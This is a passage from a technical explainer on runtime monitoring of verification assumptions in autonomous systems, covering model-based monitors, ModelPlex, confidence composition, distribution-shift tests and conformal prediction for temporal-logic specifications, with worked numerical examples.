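With this addition, a component can no longer satisfy its contract vacuously without a warning.

Sokolsky and colleagues use the example of a program that adds up the distance travelled from a stream of GPS readings. Assumption A is that each reading has its own line and consists of a time, a latitude between −90 and 90 and a longitude between −180 and 180, and that the times never decrease. The monitor checks the numbers the program receives after a software library has read them from the stream. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program. One reads number by number and skips line breaks, while the other reads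 line by line and uses the first three numbers on each line.

If a new sensor adds the altitude to every reading, the number-by-number version reads the altitude, say 300 m, as the next time, and then reads the actual next time, say 101 seconds, as a latitude. Latitude cannot exceed 90 degrees, so the monitor raises an alarm, and more alarms follow as the stream continues. The line-by-line version ignores the fourth number and computes the right distance.

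If the sensor stops sending line breaks, the number-by-number version works as before, but the line-by-line version treats the whole stream as one line, uses the first reading and discards the rest. Every number it uses is within the permitted range, so the monitor raises no alarm while the program reports a wrong distance. Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues had checked that correctly formatted input never sets off the monitor in either version. An alarm therefore means that A was violated, but the monitor can still miss violations. They suggest adding a count of the readings at the end of the stream so that a monitor can detect missing ones.

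### Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor can detect a violation too late. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) simulated a service robot that drives towards an oncoming obstacle. The robot brakes when the gap between them shrinks to the sum of its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover in the meantime at 0.2 m/s, and a buffer. They verified with a model checker that a robot following this rule never hits anything while it is moving, provided no obstacle exceeds 0.2 m/s. The requirement allows an obstacle to run into the robot after the robot has stopped.

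The next tests used faster obstacles. A monitor compared each obstacle's speed with the assumed maximum, and the robot began to brake when it observed an obstacle exceeding that speed within a set radius. When the radius suited the obstacle's speed, the robot collided less often and met its safety requirement in some situations that the original assumption did not cover. It still collided when the obstacle was too fast. When the radius was too small, it collided even with obstacles that kept to 0.2 m/s.

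A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the robot needs 1 m and 2 s to stop, ignoring the buffer. An obstacle moving at 0.2 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time, so the robot must start braking when the obstacle is 1.4 m away. At 0.5 m/s, the obstacle covers 1 m, so the robot must start braking at 2 m. A radius of 1.6 m is enough only for obstacles moving at up to 0.3 m/s. With this radius, the monitor raises the highest obstacle speed the robot can cope with from 0.2 to 0.3 m/s, but the guarantee still depends on a maximum speed.

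### Inferring what no sensor reports

A robot can measure an obstacle's speed, but many assumptions concern things that no sensor reports, such as whether a heating element has failed. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, give the monitor a model of the system as well as a formula to check. The three-valued monitors for temporal logic consider every way a run could continue. This monitor considers only the runs of the model that fit the observations so far, and it has four verdicts:

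- "Out of model" means that no run of the model fits the observations.
- "Conditionally true" means that at least one run fits, and that every run that fits satisfies the formula.
- "Conditionally false" means that at least one run fits, and that every run that fits violates the formula.
- "Inconclusive" means that some of the runs that fit satisfy the formula and others violate it.

The word "conditionally" means that the verdict depends on the model. The monitor keeps a description of all the states the system could be in. After each reading, it computes which states could come next and discards those that are inconsistent with the reading. If none remain, the verdict is "out of model". Otherwise, a model checker determines whether the formula can still turn out true from the remaining states, and whether it can still turn out false.

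Cimatti and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that should heat up to a temperature of 100. In their model, the temperature starts at 0 and never leaves the range from 0 to 100. While the heater is on, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 at each step until it reaches 100. While the heater is off, it falls by 10 to 20 at each step until it reaches 0. A command switches the heater on, and after that only a fault can switch it off. A fault is permanent. The monitor receives the temperature and the switch-on command, but no direct information about the heater or the fault. The requirement is that whenever the command comes, the temperature eventually reaches 100:

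G (command → F (temperature = 100))

Without the model, a monitor could never reach a verdict, just as with the rule that every request is eventually served. With the model, three readings are enough:

| Temperature | Switch-on command | What the model implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | The heater is on, because the next reading is higher |
| 20 | no | The heater is off, because the next reading is lower, and only a fault can have switched it off |
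| 10 | yes | The heater stays off, because faults are permanent |

The tank never reaches 100 in any run of the model that fits these readings. The verdict is "conditionally false", although the monitor has no sensor for faults.

A model can also let the monitor reach a verdict earlier. Suppose the tank must reach 100 within seven steps of the command. If it is still below 40 after four steps, three more steps at the fastest rate of 20 per step cannot bring it to 100, so the monitor can report the violation three steps before the deadline.

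If the temperature jumped from 20 to 55, the verdict would be "out of model", because the model allows a rise of at most 20 in one step. A rise from 20 to 25 would get the same verdict, because below the maximum temperature the model also excludes rises of less than 10. The verdict does not distinguish between a broken thermometer, a second heater and a mistake in the model.

### A draught that the model leaves out

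Suppose the heater works, but someone opens a door after the second reading and a draught cools the tank from 20 to 10. The readings are again 0, 20 and 10, so the monitor again outputs "conditionally false". Its verdict implies a permanent fault that never occurred, and an engineer who relied on it might replace a working heater.

The monitor has made no error by its own definition, because the model has no draughts and so every run of it that fits the readings contains a fault. "Out of model" would have been a useful warning, but the monitor gives it only when nothing in the model can explain the readings, and here a fault explains them exactly.

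If someone then closes the door and the tank warms from 10 to 25, the verdict changes to "out of model", since a tank with a permanent fault cannot warm up. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of the method that handles exact times, and proves that in this version a verdict of true or false can change only if the observations stop being consistent with the model. But if the draught continued and the tank cooled to 0 and stayed there, the false explanation would fit every later reading too.

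The designers could add draughts to the model. The readings 0, 20 and 10 would then fit both a fault and a draught, and the verdict would be "inconclusive" until later readings ruled one out. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues prove in general that stricter assumptions can only make verdicts more specific. Designers therefore have to choose between a narrow model, which gives early and definite verdicts that may rest on a false assumption, and a broad one, which often gives no definite verdict.

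In some cases no observation could expose the false assumption. In one of their examples, the specification requires an event a within the first 10 units of time and no event b within the first 20. The monitor can observe a but not b. The designers assume that b never happens in the first unit of time or within ten units after an a. The monitor records an a at time 0, another between times 6 and 7, and a third between times 15 and 16. Together, these rule out any b before time 25, so at time 16 the monitor outputs "satisfied". If b can follow a sooner than the designers think, this verdict may be wrong. The monitor will never output "out of model" for that reason, because it cannot observe b.

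### Whether the model could have produced the last step

Aniculaesei and colleagues simulated a robot running a Python program that they had written by hand from the verified model. If they had made a mistake in that translation, the proof would still have been correct for the model but might not have applied to the program. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses both this gap between model and program and the gap between the model and the physical world. Its method uses a further proof to derive a monitor from the verified model.

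The starting point is a theorem of the form

A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S

Here ctrl is the model of the controller, and plant is the set of equations for the physical system. The star means that the two steps repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every run of". The theorem is that if A is true at the start, the safety condition S is true after every run.

At runtime the monitor compares two successive sets of readings, x and x⁺, and asks whether the model could have produced the change from one to the other. If it could have produced every step, the whole run is one that the theorem covers, and so the run is safe. In logical notation the question is whether

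⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺)

is true, where the angle brackets mean "after at least one run of". Answering it directly would mean solving equations and trying alternatives while the system is moving. A theorem prover therefore works on the formula in advance and reduces it to plain arithmetic on x and x⁺, with a proof that whenever the arithmetic condition is true, the original formula is true as well. During the run, the monitor only has to insert the readings.

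Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, derives such conditions for a bouncing ball. Someone drops the ball from height H, and the safety condition is that its height x stays between 0 and H. Its velocity is v, with upward counted as positive. Gravity accelerates it downwards at g, and each bounce reverses its velocity and multiplies it by a factor c between 0 and 1. For the ball's flight between bounces, the monitor checks that

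2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

and also that the velocity has not increased and that neither height is negative. The equation expresses conservation of energy, so that any height the ball loses must appear as speed.

If g is 10 m/s² and the ball is dropped from 5 m, then after 0.6 s it has fallen 1.8 m, to a height of 3.2 m, and is moving at 6 m/s. The left side is 20 × (3.2 − 5) = −36 and the right side is 0 − 36 = −36, so the step passes. If air resistance had slowed the ball to 5.5 m/s at the same height, the right side would be about −30, and the monitor would raise an alarm. The alarm would be false, because air resistance only lowers the bounce. Mitsch and Platzer note that monitors need some slack for effects the model neglects. The designers have to decide how much, and more slack also lets larger real deviations pass.

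The equation doesn't include time. If someone held the ball still at 5 m for a minute before letting go, both sides would be zero and the monitor would raise no alarm, even though an unsupported ball would have fallen. The safety proof doesn't depend on how long the ball takes to fall, so the monitor derived from it doesn't check this. It detects only the departures from the model that matter to this proof, so it isn't a general test of the model's accuracy.

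### Before an action and after an effect

Platzer treats the bounce as the ball's controller. For example, suppose a paddle hits the ball back up at a speed chosen by software. With c = 0.5, a ball that arrives at 10 m/s should leave at 5 m/s, but the software commands 12 m/s. A controller monitor compares the command with the permitted value before the paddle moves, and replaces it with 5 m/s. Without this check, the ball would rise to 7.2 m. A monitor that checked only the height would raise its alarm about half a second after the hit, when the ball passed 5 m.

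When a gust of wind lifts the ball, there is no command to inspect. The monitor has to wait for the next reading and compare it with the model's prediction, and by then the ball has already moved. In Platzer's summary, a veto overrides a control decision, but when the physics doesn't match the model, it can only trigger the best available fallback.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves a theorem for each case. If the fallback replaces a bad command before it takes effect, and the physical system then follows the model, the system stays in the states that the safety proof covers. If the physical system itself departs from the model, the theorem guarantees this only when the fallback starts from the state in which the departure began. But the monitor detects the departure from its effects, after the system has left that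 state.

To allow for such departures, ModelPlex includes a prediction monitor, which adds a safety margin before each action. Suppose a tank holds at most 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller may have to wait 2 seconds to adjust the flow again. According to the model, an inflow of 0.5 litres per second is just safe, because it adds 1 litre in that time. If the designers assume the real flow can exceed the command by up to 0.1 litres per second, the prediction monitor permits only 0.4. At that setting, a valve that let in 0.3 litres per second too much would still make the tank overflow. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible without some limit on how far reality can depart from the model, so the designers have to assume one.

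### Combining monitors

A guarantee usually depends on several assumptions, each with its own monitor. If each monitor outputs yes or no, a program can require every output to be yes. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) study this arrangement for a robot that patrols several regions. The robot's uncertainty about a region grows while it is elsewhere and shrinks while it observes the region. This uncertainty must stay below a limit. The researchers compute a set of healthy states for each region in advance, and the monitor checks that the robot is in every set.

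Computing a separate set for each region provably gives exactly the same verdicts as computing one set for the whole system, provided that the uncertainty about one region does not directly influence the uncertainty about another. In an example with two regions, the separate sets took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds to compute, while the single set took 3,319 seconds.

Other monitors can only estimate how likely an assumption is to be true. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine these estimates for systems steered by a neural network. They first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and they combine the confidences, in the simplest case by multiplying them. If two independent assumptions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8,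 both are true with probability 0.72.

Each monitor's confidence has to be calibrated, so that when it outputs 0.8, for example, the assumption is true 80 per cent of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues record the monitors' outputs and whether each assumption was actually true. They use half of these records to fit a curve that corrects each monitor's outputs, and the other half to measure the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a monitor's confidence and how often the assumption is true. Suppose a monitor's outputs fall into two groups. The first group contains 60 per cent of the outputs and averages 0.9, but the assumption is true in 80 per cent of those cases. The second contains the other 40 per cent and averages 0.3, but the assumption is true in 35 per cent of those cases. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

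Confidence in the assumptions is a good estimate of safety only if the system usually fails when they are false. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the error in predicting safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The term e₁ bounds the chance that a run is safe but the model cannot account for it, e₂ bounds the chance that a run of the model is safe but violates the assumptions, and e₃ is the combined monitor's error in estimating the assumptions. Assumptions much stricter than safety requires would make e₂ large, and the monitor would keep raising alarms in runs that end safely.

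### A car in a valley and a vehicle over a pipeline

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One is the mountain car, a standard machine learning problem in which a car with a weak engine must back up one slope to gain the speed to climb the other. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. The state assumption is that the starting position and the sensor errors lie in the range for which the proof succeeded. The motion assumption is that the car moves as the model predicts for the gentler of two possible hills. The researchers recorded 2,002 runs.

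The other system is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. Here the state assumption concerns the vehicle's current distance and heading, and the motion assumption is again that it moves as the model predicts. There were 194 runs, and in a third of them, on average, a fin jammed and limited how fast the vehicle could turn.

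The table gives the expected calibration error of each method when its output serves as a prediction of safety. Lower is better.

| Source of the confidence | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | 0.079 |

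For the mountain car, multiplying the confidences roughly halved the error. The state monitor estimated the state assumption very accurately, with an error of 0.021, but it predicted safety badly because a car with a good start can still fail on the steeper hill.

For the underwater vehicle, the product was not meaningfully better calibrated than the state monitor alone. The difference between 0.107 and 0.111 is far smaller than the 0.03 to 0.04 variation between random splits of the data. The product did separate safe from unsafe moments slightly better. It gave a random safe moment higher confidence than a random unsafe one 82 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the state monitor and 66 per cent for the motion monitor.

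The weighted average did worse than the product on both systems. With equal weights, confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.5, even though one of the assumptions is almost certainly false. Their product is about 0.05. Logistic regression, which learns how to combine the two outputs, had the lowest error or tied for it. But it needs recordings of both monitors from the same runs, so engineers can no longer develop and calibrate each monitor separately.

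When the assumptions were false, the mountain car still succeeded 18 per cent of the time and the underwater vehicle 6 per cent. Violations predicted failure well in these experiments, partly because of how the researchers chose the assumptions.

For safety, too much confidence is worse than too little. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the product's outputs into ten ranges, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst range for each system. They recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overstatement in every range on average, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.31, mostly because of underconfidence. For the mountain car, the worst overstatement hardly changed. They suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

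### When assumptions fail together

Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they are not if one cause can make both false. The invented car's guarantee holds only if its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s² and its camera can detect obstacles from at least 35 m away. Heavy rain can make both assumptions false at once.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that it is conservative to treat assumptions as independent unless they share a cause of violation. But for a guarantee that needs both assumptions, treating them as independent is conservative when they do share a cause. The table compares the result under independence with two extreme cases, with each assumption true in 90 per cent of runs. The last column is for a guarantee that needs only one of the assumptions, as when a robot has two distance sensors and can work with either.

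| How violations coincide | Both true | At least one true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Always together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If rain always breaks both assumptions together, both are true in 90 per cent of runs, so the product of 0.81 is too cautious and leads to false alarms. The product is overconfident when the violations never occur together, for example when heat weakens the brakes and cold affects the camera. Both assumptions are then true in 80 per cent of runs, so the difference is small, but it grows as violations become more frequent. If each assumption fails in half of all runs and they never fail together, they are never both true, yet the product is 0.25.

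A shared cause of failure is dangerous when one sensor backs up another. If each sensor has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the independence formula gives a 1 per cent chance that both fail. But if every failure comes from rain that blinds both at once, the real chance is 10 per cent. A monitor using the formula would underestimate the risk and fail to raise some alarms.

The product can be too low overall and still be far too high in the conditions that matter. Suppose it rains in 10 per cent of the car's runs, both assumptions fail whenever it rains and only then, and neither monitor can detect rain. Each monitor always outputs 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated over all runs. In the rain the product is still 0.81, but the true probability that both assumptions hold is zero.

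Engineers can test for independence by recording both assumptions in the same runs and comparing how often both hold with the product of their separate rates. They need to repeat the test at each confidence level the monitors report, because the proofs by Ruchkin and colleagues require independence at a given level. The researchers found that the assumptions were approximately independent in both experiments. The mountain car's simulator chose the starting conditions and the steepness of the hill separately, so there was little reason to expect a shared cause. For the underwater vehicle, a jammed fin was a possible shared cause, because it violates the motion assumption and can also carry the vehicle out of the positions that the state assumption covers.

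Neither of the underwater vehicle's assumptions is about fins, but the motion monitor could respond to a jammed fin because the vehicle then turned more slowly than the model allowed. Ruchkin and colleagues count this as an advantage, since designers don't have to list every possible fault in advance. But the fault has to change something a monitor measures, in a way that is inconsistent with the model. An unlisted assumption has no monitor and is left out of the product, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1.

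## Testing a statistical bound against observed results

A robot can fail more often when an assumption that nobody listed stops holding. A monitor that counts failures can detect the increase without information about its cause, as long as it has a failure rate for comparison. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) calculate an upper limit on that rate during training. If the robot's failure rate in use exceeds the limit by more than chance can plausibly explain, their monitor reports a harmful distribution shift, meaning one that makes the robot perform worse.

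### A bound from the training data

The method needs a cost between 0 and 1 for every run. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, the cost is 0 if it lifts the mug and 1 if it fails, so its expected cost is its failure rate. For a drone, the cost can be a fraction that rises as the drone passes closer to an obstacle.

The average cost in training is usually lower than the cost in use. Training selects a policy, the program that turns sensor readings into actions, because it does well on the training runs, and some of that success is luck. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits how large the difference can be. Before looking at the training data, engineers choose a probability distribution over possible policies, called the prior. Training on m environments then produces a second distribution, the posterior, which favours policies with low costs. Finally, the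 engineers draw one policy at random from the posterior and deploy it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost is at most

C̄ = C + √R, where R = (D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m

C is the policy's average cost in training, and D measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. Fitting the policy closely to the training data loosens the bound, and using more environments tightens it. With 10,000 environments and a δ of 1 per cent, √R is at least 0.033.

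Farid and colleagues report a bound of 0.1 for an arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, again with a δ of 1 per cent. The formula gives at least 0.14 for 500 environments, so they presumably used a tighter version. The bound applies to new mugs only if they come from the same distribution as the training mugs. The monitor tests whether the arm's results are consistent with that condition.

### "Shifted", "not shifted" and "unknown"

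After n runs in use, the monitor averages their costs. Let τ be the amount by which this average exceeds the bound C̄, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the expected cost is still no higher than in training. The probability of an average at least as high as the observed one, known as the p-value, is then at most

exp(−2nτ²)

The monitor outputs "shifted" if this number is at or below a threshold that engineers chose in advance, such as 0.05. The table applies the formula to 10 trials with a bound of 0.1. The last column gives the exact probability of at least that many failures when each trial has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

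| Failures in 10 trials | τ | exp(−2nτ²) | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.449 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.041 | 0.002 |

An output of "shifted" requires at least five failures. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any cost between 0 and 1 and is loose in this case. If every run either succeeds or fails, engineers could use the exact probability instead, and four failures would be enough.

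A second test can show that performance has not become worse. The monitor outputs "not shifted" if the observed average cost is far enough below C − √R, a lower bound on the training cost. This takes many runs for a policy that rarely fails. The arm's lower bound is at most 0.1, so even with no failures the monitor would need at least 150 runs, since exp(−2 × 150 × 0.1²) is just under 0.05. If neither test reaches its threshold, the monitor outputs "unknown", as it would for the arm after ten successes in a row.

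Farid and colleagues also present a version in which engineers set the highest acceptable rates of false and missed alarms. This version subtracts a margin for chance from the observed average and compares the result with C̄. It also allows for the possibility that the training bound is wrong, which makes it slightly more cautious. If engineers accept 5 per cent false alarms and assign 1 per cent of that to the training bound, the margin for 10 trials is 0.401. Five failures then give 0.5 − 0.401 = 0.099, just short of the 0.1 needed. The limit on missed alarms covers only wrong outputs of "not shifted". An output of "unknown" during a harmful shift does not count as a missed alarm, although the robot carries on without a warning.

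### Mugs, bowls and a drone in the wind

Farid and colleagues trained the arm on mugs and then gave it bowls. The monitor detected the change after 4 trials in simulation and 3 with a real arm, and it raised no alarm for new mugs. In another test, they placed the mugs at random over increasingly wide areas. The monitor output "shifted" for ranges of 0.4 and 0.5 m in simulation, but only for 0.5 m with the real arm.

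One experiment, on a drone that flies between obstacles, compared the cost-based monitor with two common detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which examine the outputs of the drone's neural network. One test used courses with four randomly placed obstacles, which differed from the training courses, but the drone's expected cost was almost the same (0.02 lower). The two detectors raised an alarm for 100 and 98.6 per cent of the sets of ten courses, and the cost-based monitor for 0.1 per cent.

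Next they placed a fan beside the course. The drone's policy receives only a depth image, which does not show wind, so a detector that relies on the policy's output could not have detected it. The cost-based monitor's confidence in a shift rose with the wind speed, and it output "shifted" at the top wind speed of about 5 m/s. But when they deliberately made the course harder by narrowing the gaps between obstacles, ten flights with the real drone produced a p-value bound of about 0.19, which was too high for the monitor to confirm a shift.

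These results depend on a cost that the robot can measure. An arm can use a camera or a force sensor to check whether it is holding a mug. Farid and colleagues suggest that a drone could calculate its cost from the smallest distance its depth sensor reports. But if the sensor misses an obstacle, the drone will record a low cost for a near miss.

The monitor also has to wait for failures before it can detect a shift. Dropping three bowls does little harm, but the hypothetical car would have to fail to stop several times. Farid and colleagues propose using predicted costs to avoid this, but leave it to future work.

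The p-value formula is valid only if engineers fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If they test 20 separate batches, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A monitor in continuous use tests one growing record after every run, which also raises the chance of a false alarm above 5 per cent.

### Testing after every run

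Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem with simulated coin tosses. They calculated a standard lower limit on the coin's chance of heads, which should be too high in at most 10 per cent of cases. When they checked the limit once, its error rate stayed within 10 per cent. When they recalculated it repeatedly as the tosses accumulated, the share of sequences in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10 per cent.

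One remedy is to divide the permitted 10 per cent among all the tests, but each test then needs much stronger evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of limits, one after each run, which are all correct at once with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

where L is the current lower limit on the failure rate in use, U is an upper limit on the failure rate before deployment, and ε is the increase that engineers are willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs.

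Because one simulation used only 1,000 test cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured failure rate. ε added another 5 points, so a system that failed 5 per cent of its tests would set off an alarm only once the monitor had enough evidence of a failure rate above 12.5 per cent. Small increases also take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows this in a similar setting, where the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

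Because the test is based on failures, it ignores changes that look serious but do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether a neural network's error rate rose by 10 points. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the least serious distortion to the human eye. But the monitor needs the correct answers for at least some of the images, even if they arrive late.

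When conditions drift, the test applies to the average failure rate since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose a robot fails 5 per cent of the time for 10,000 runs and 20 per cent of the time after that. Its average reaches 10 per cent only after another 5,000 runs. To react faster, engineers can start a new test at every run and raise an alarm when any of them does, but the guarantee is then weaker, namely that false alarms come at least 1/δ runs apart on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still used the original test as its benchmark.

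### How conformal prediction sets a limit on errors

All these monitors react to failures that have already happened. To warn of a failure in advance, a monitor must predict the rest of the run and allow for prediction error. Conformal prediction, the family of methods whose guarantees hold on average over inputs, calculates how large that allowance must be.

Suppose a program predicts the stopping distance of the invented car, and engineers have recorded how far the car overshot the prediction in each of 99 past stops. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 3 m. The next error will be at most 3 m with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The reason is that the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 errors, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the limit. In general, with k past errors and an allowed failure probability of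 δ, the limit is the error in place

⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this number is greater than k, the method can't give a finite limit. A guarantee of 95 per cent therefore needs at least 19 past runs, and one of 99.9 per cent needs at least 999.

The argument requires only that the 100 errors be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It doesn't depend on how good the predictions are or how the errors are distributed. Exchangeability fails if the brakes wear out gradually, because later errors tend to be larger and the next error is therefore more likely to be the largest. It also fails if engineers recorded the past stops in summer and the car is now driving in winter. Successive readings within one run aren't exchangeable either, because each resembles the one before, so engineers usually treat a whole run as a single data point.

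The 95 per cent is also an average over all the sets of past runs engineers might have collected. With 19 past runs, the limit is the largest of the 19 errors. The chance that all 19 fall among the smallest 90 per cent of possible errors is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. About one team in seven would therefore get a limit that covers less than 90 per cent of future runs, and could not detect this from its 19 errors.

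### Betting against exchangeability

A monitor can test exchangeability while the system is in use. After each run, it calculates the share of all errors so far that are at least as large as the latest error, breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, this share, called the conformal p-value, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors grow, small p-values become more common.

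*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that places imaginary bets on these values, starting with a stake of 1. When it bets on small values, each new value p multiplies its money by 1 − (p − 0.5), so a value of 0.1 turns 1 into 1.4 and a value of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. Under exchangeability, gains and losses balance on average, and statisticians call the record of such fair bets a martingale. The probability that the money ever reaches c times the initial stake is then at most 1/c, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If every new value were 0.1, the money would pass 100 after 14 runs.

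The monitor can also bet on large values, which become more common when the errors shrink, so it can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Prinster and colleagues trained a network on data from a US survey of medical expenditure and then changed the mix of people. The share of correct prediction intervals rose, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. Their version, WATCH, estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It raised no alarm in this test. It is designed to raise one only when the mix changes too much for reweighting to work or when the same input starts to lead to different outcomes. A second martingale, which monitors only the inputs, helps engineers distinguish these two causes.

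The table gives the average number of observations each method needed to detect a harmful change in outcomes, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 1 per cent.

| Data | WATCH | Test by Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast on all three, partly because the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas has to set aside extra data to estimate the failure rate before deployment.

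The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out of the main theorem the assumption that new observations may depend on earlier ones, but not on the order in which the earlier ones came. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with only three observations and added the condition. The condition is automatically true in the case their experiments tested, so the results still stand.

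### Predicting the robustness score

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) combines conformal prediction with the robustness score of a temporal formula. Partway through a run, a neural network predicts the remaining states. The monitor joins them to the states already observed and calculates the score of the whole trace. Engineers know from past runs how much such predicted scores exceeded the true ones, and conformal prediction turns these errors into a limit on the excess.

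Suppose the delivery robot must keep at least 2 m from obstacles, and the error in the predicted score is at most 0.6 m with 95 per cent probability. If the predicted score is 1.0 m, the lower limit on the true score is 0.4 m, and the monitor can report that the robot will obey the rule. If the predicted score is 0.4 m, the lower limit is −0.2 m, so the robot may still obey the rule, but the monitor can't guarantee it.

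This is the direct method. In the indirect method, the monitor first calculates a region around each predicted state, then takes the lowest score that any path through these regions could have. Engineers can see which future moment causes a low score. In both methods the network predicts states rather than scores, so engineers don't have to retrain it when the formula changes.

With either method the guarantee is an average over all runs, so it may not hold for those that began like the present one.

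### When the size of the shift is a guess

Engineers often collect past runs in a simulator and then use the monitor on a real machine, which breaks exchangeability. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) keep the guarantee by assuming that the distributions of simulated and real runs differ by at most a known amount, ε. One measure they consider is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

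With this measure, the correction is to subtract the shift from the coverage in the simulator. If a limit covers 98 per cent of errors in the simulator and the shift is at most 0.03, the limit covers at least 95 per cent in use. The table shows what a 95 per cent guarantee requires.

| Largest permitted shift | Errors the limit must cover in the simulator | Fewest past runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
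| 0.03 | 98% | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | no finite limit exists | – |

If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If engineers allow for a shift of 0.03 and the real shift is 0.10, then in the worst case the limit covers only 88 per cent of runs, and the monitor is wrong more than twice as often as the guarantee allows. Its outputs would look the same, because ε is an input that the method does not check. If the guess is too high, the limit becomes so large that the monitor can guarantee very little.

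The size of the shift is hard to guess because small differences at each step add up over a run. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an F-16 has to stay above 60 feet, and its recorded height at each time step includes random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the design data and 3.5 feet in use. At any one step, the two noise distributions are about 0.07 apart in total variation. Because the noise is independent from step to step, the distance grows to at least 0.46 over the 106 steps that the requirement covers. Engineers can instead bound the shift in the prediction errors, which can't be larger than the shift in whole runs, but they need runs from the real machine to measure it.

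When only the mix of inputs changes, engineers can reweight the past runs, as WATCH does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, do this for temporal formulas learned from data, because exchangeability often fails in practice. They estimate the weights from a small sample of runs in the new conditions and describe the result as an approximation.

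A statistical limit can be useful even outside the conditions it was calculated for. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a network to control the throttle of a simulated F-16. A program then adjusted the network's commands so that the aircraft would keep to the required speed even with the largest prediction error the conformal limit allowed. They set the limit under normal conditions and tested it with noise, delays, a throttle cap and a sudden change of target speed. The aircraft met its speed requirement in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 12 of 20 for the network alone and 15 of 20 with a simple rule that limited throttle changes. No guarantee covered these conditions, and 20 runs are too few to establish a precise success rate.

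### A monitor that works from images

A monitor needs distances and speeds to calculate a robustness score, but a robot may have only images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the scores from images and use conformal prediction to bound its errors. Engineers need the true distances for past runs, but not once the monitor is in use.

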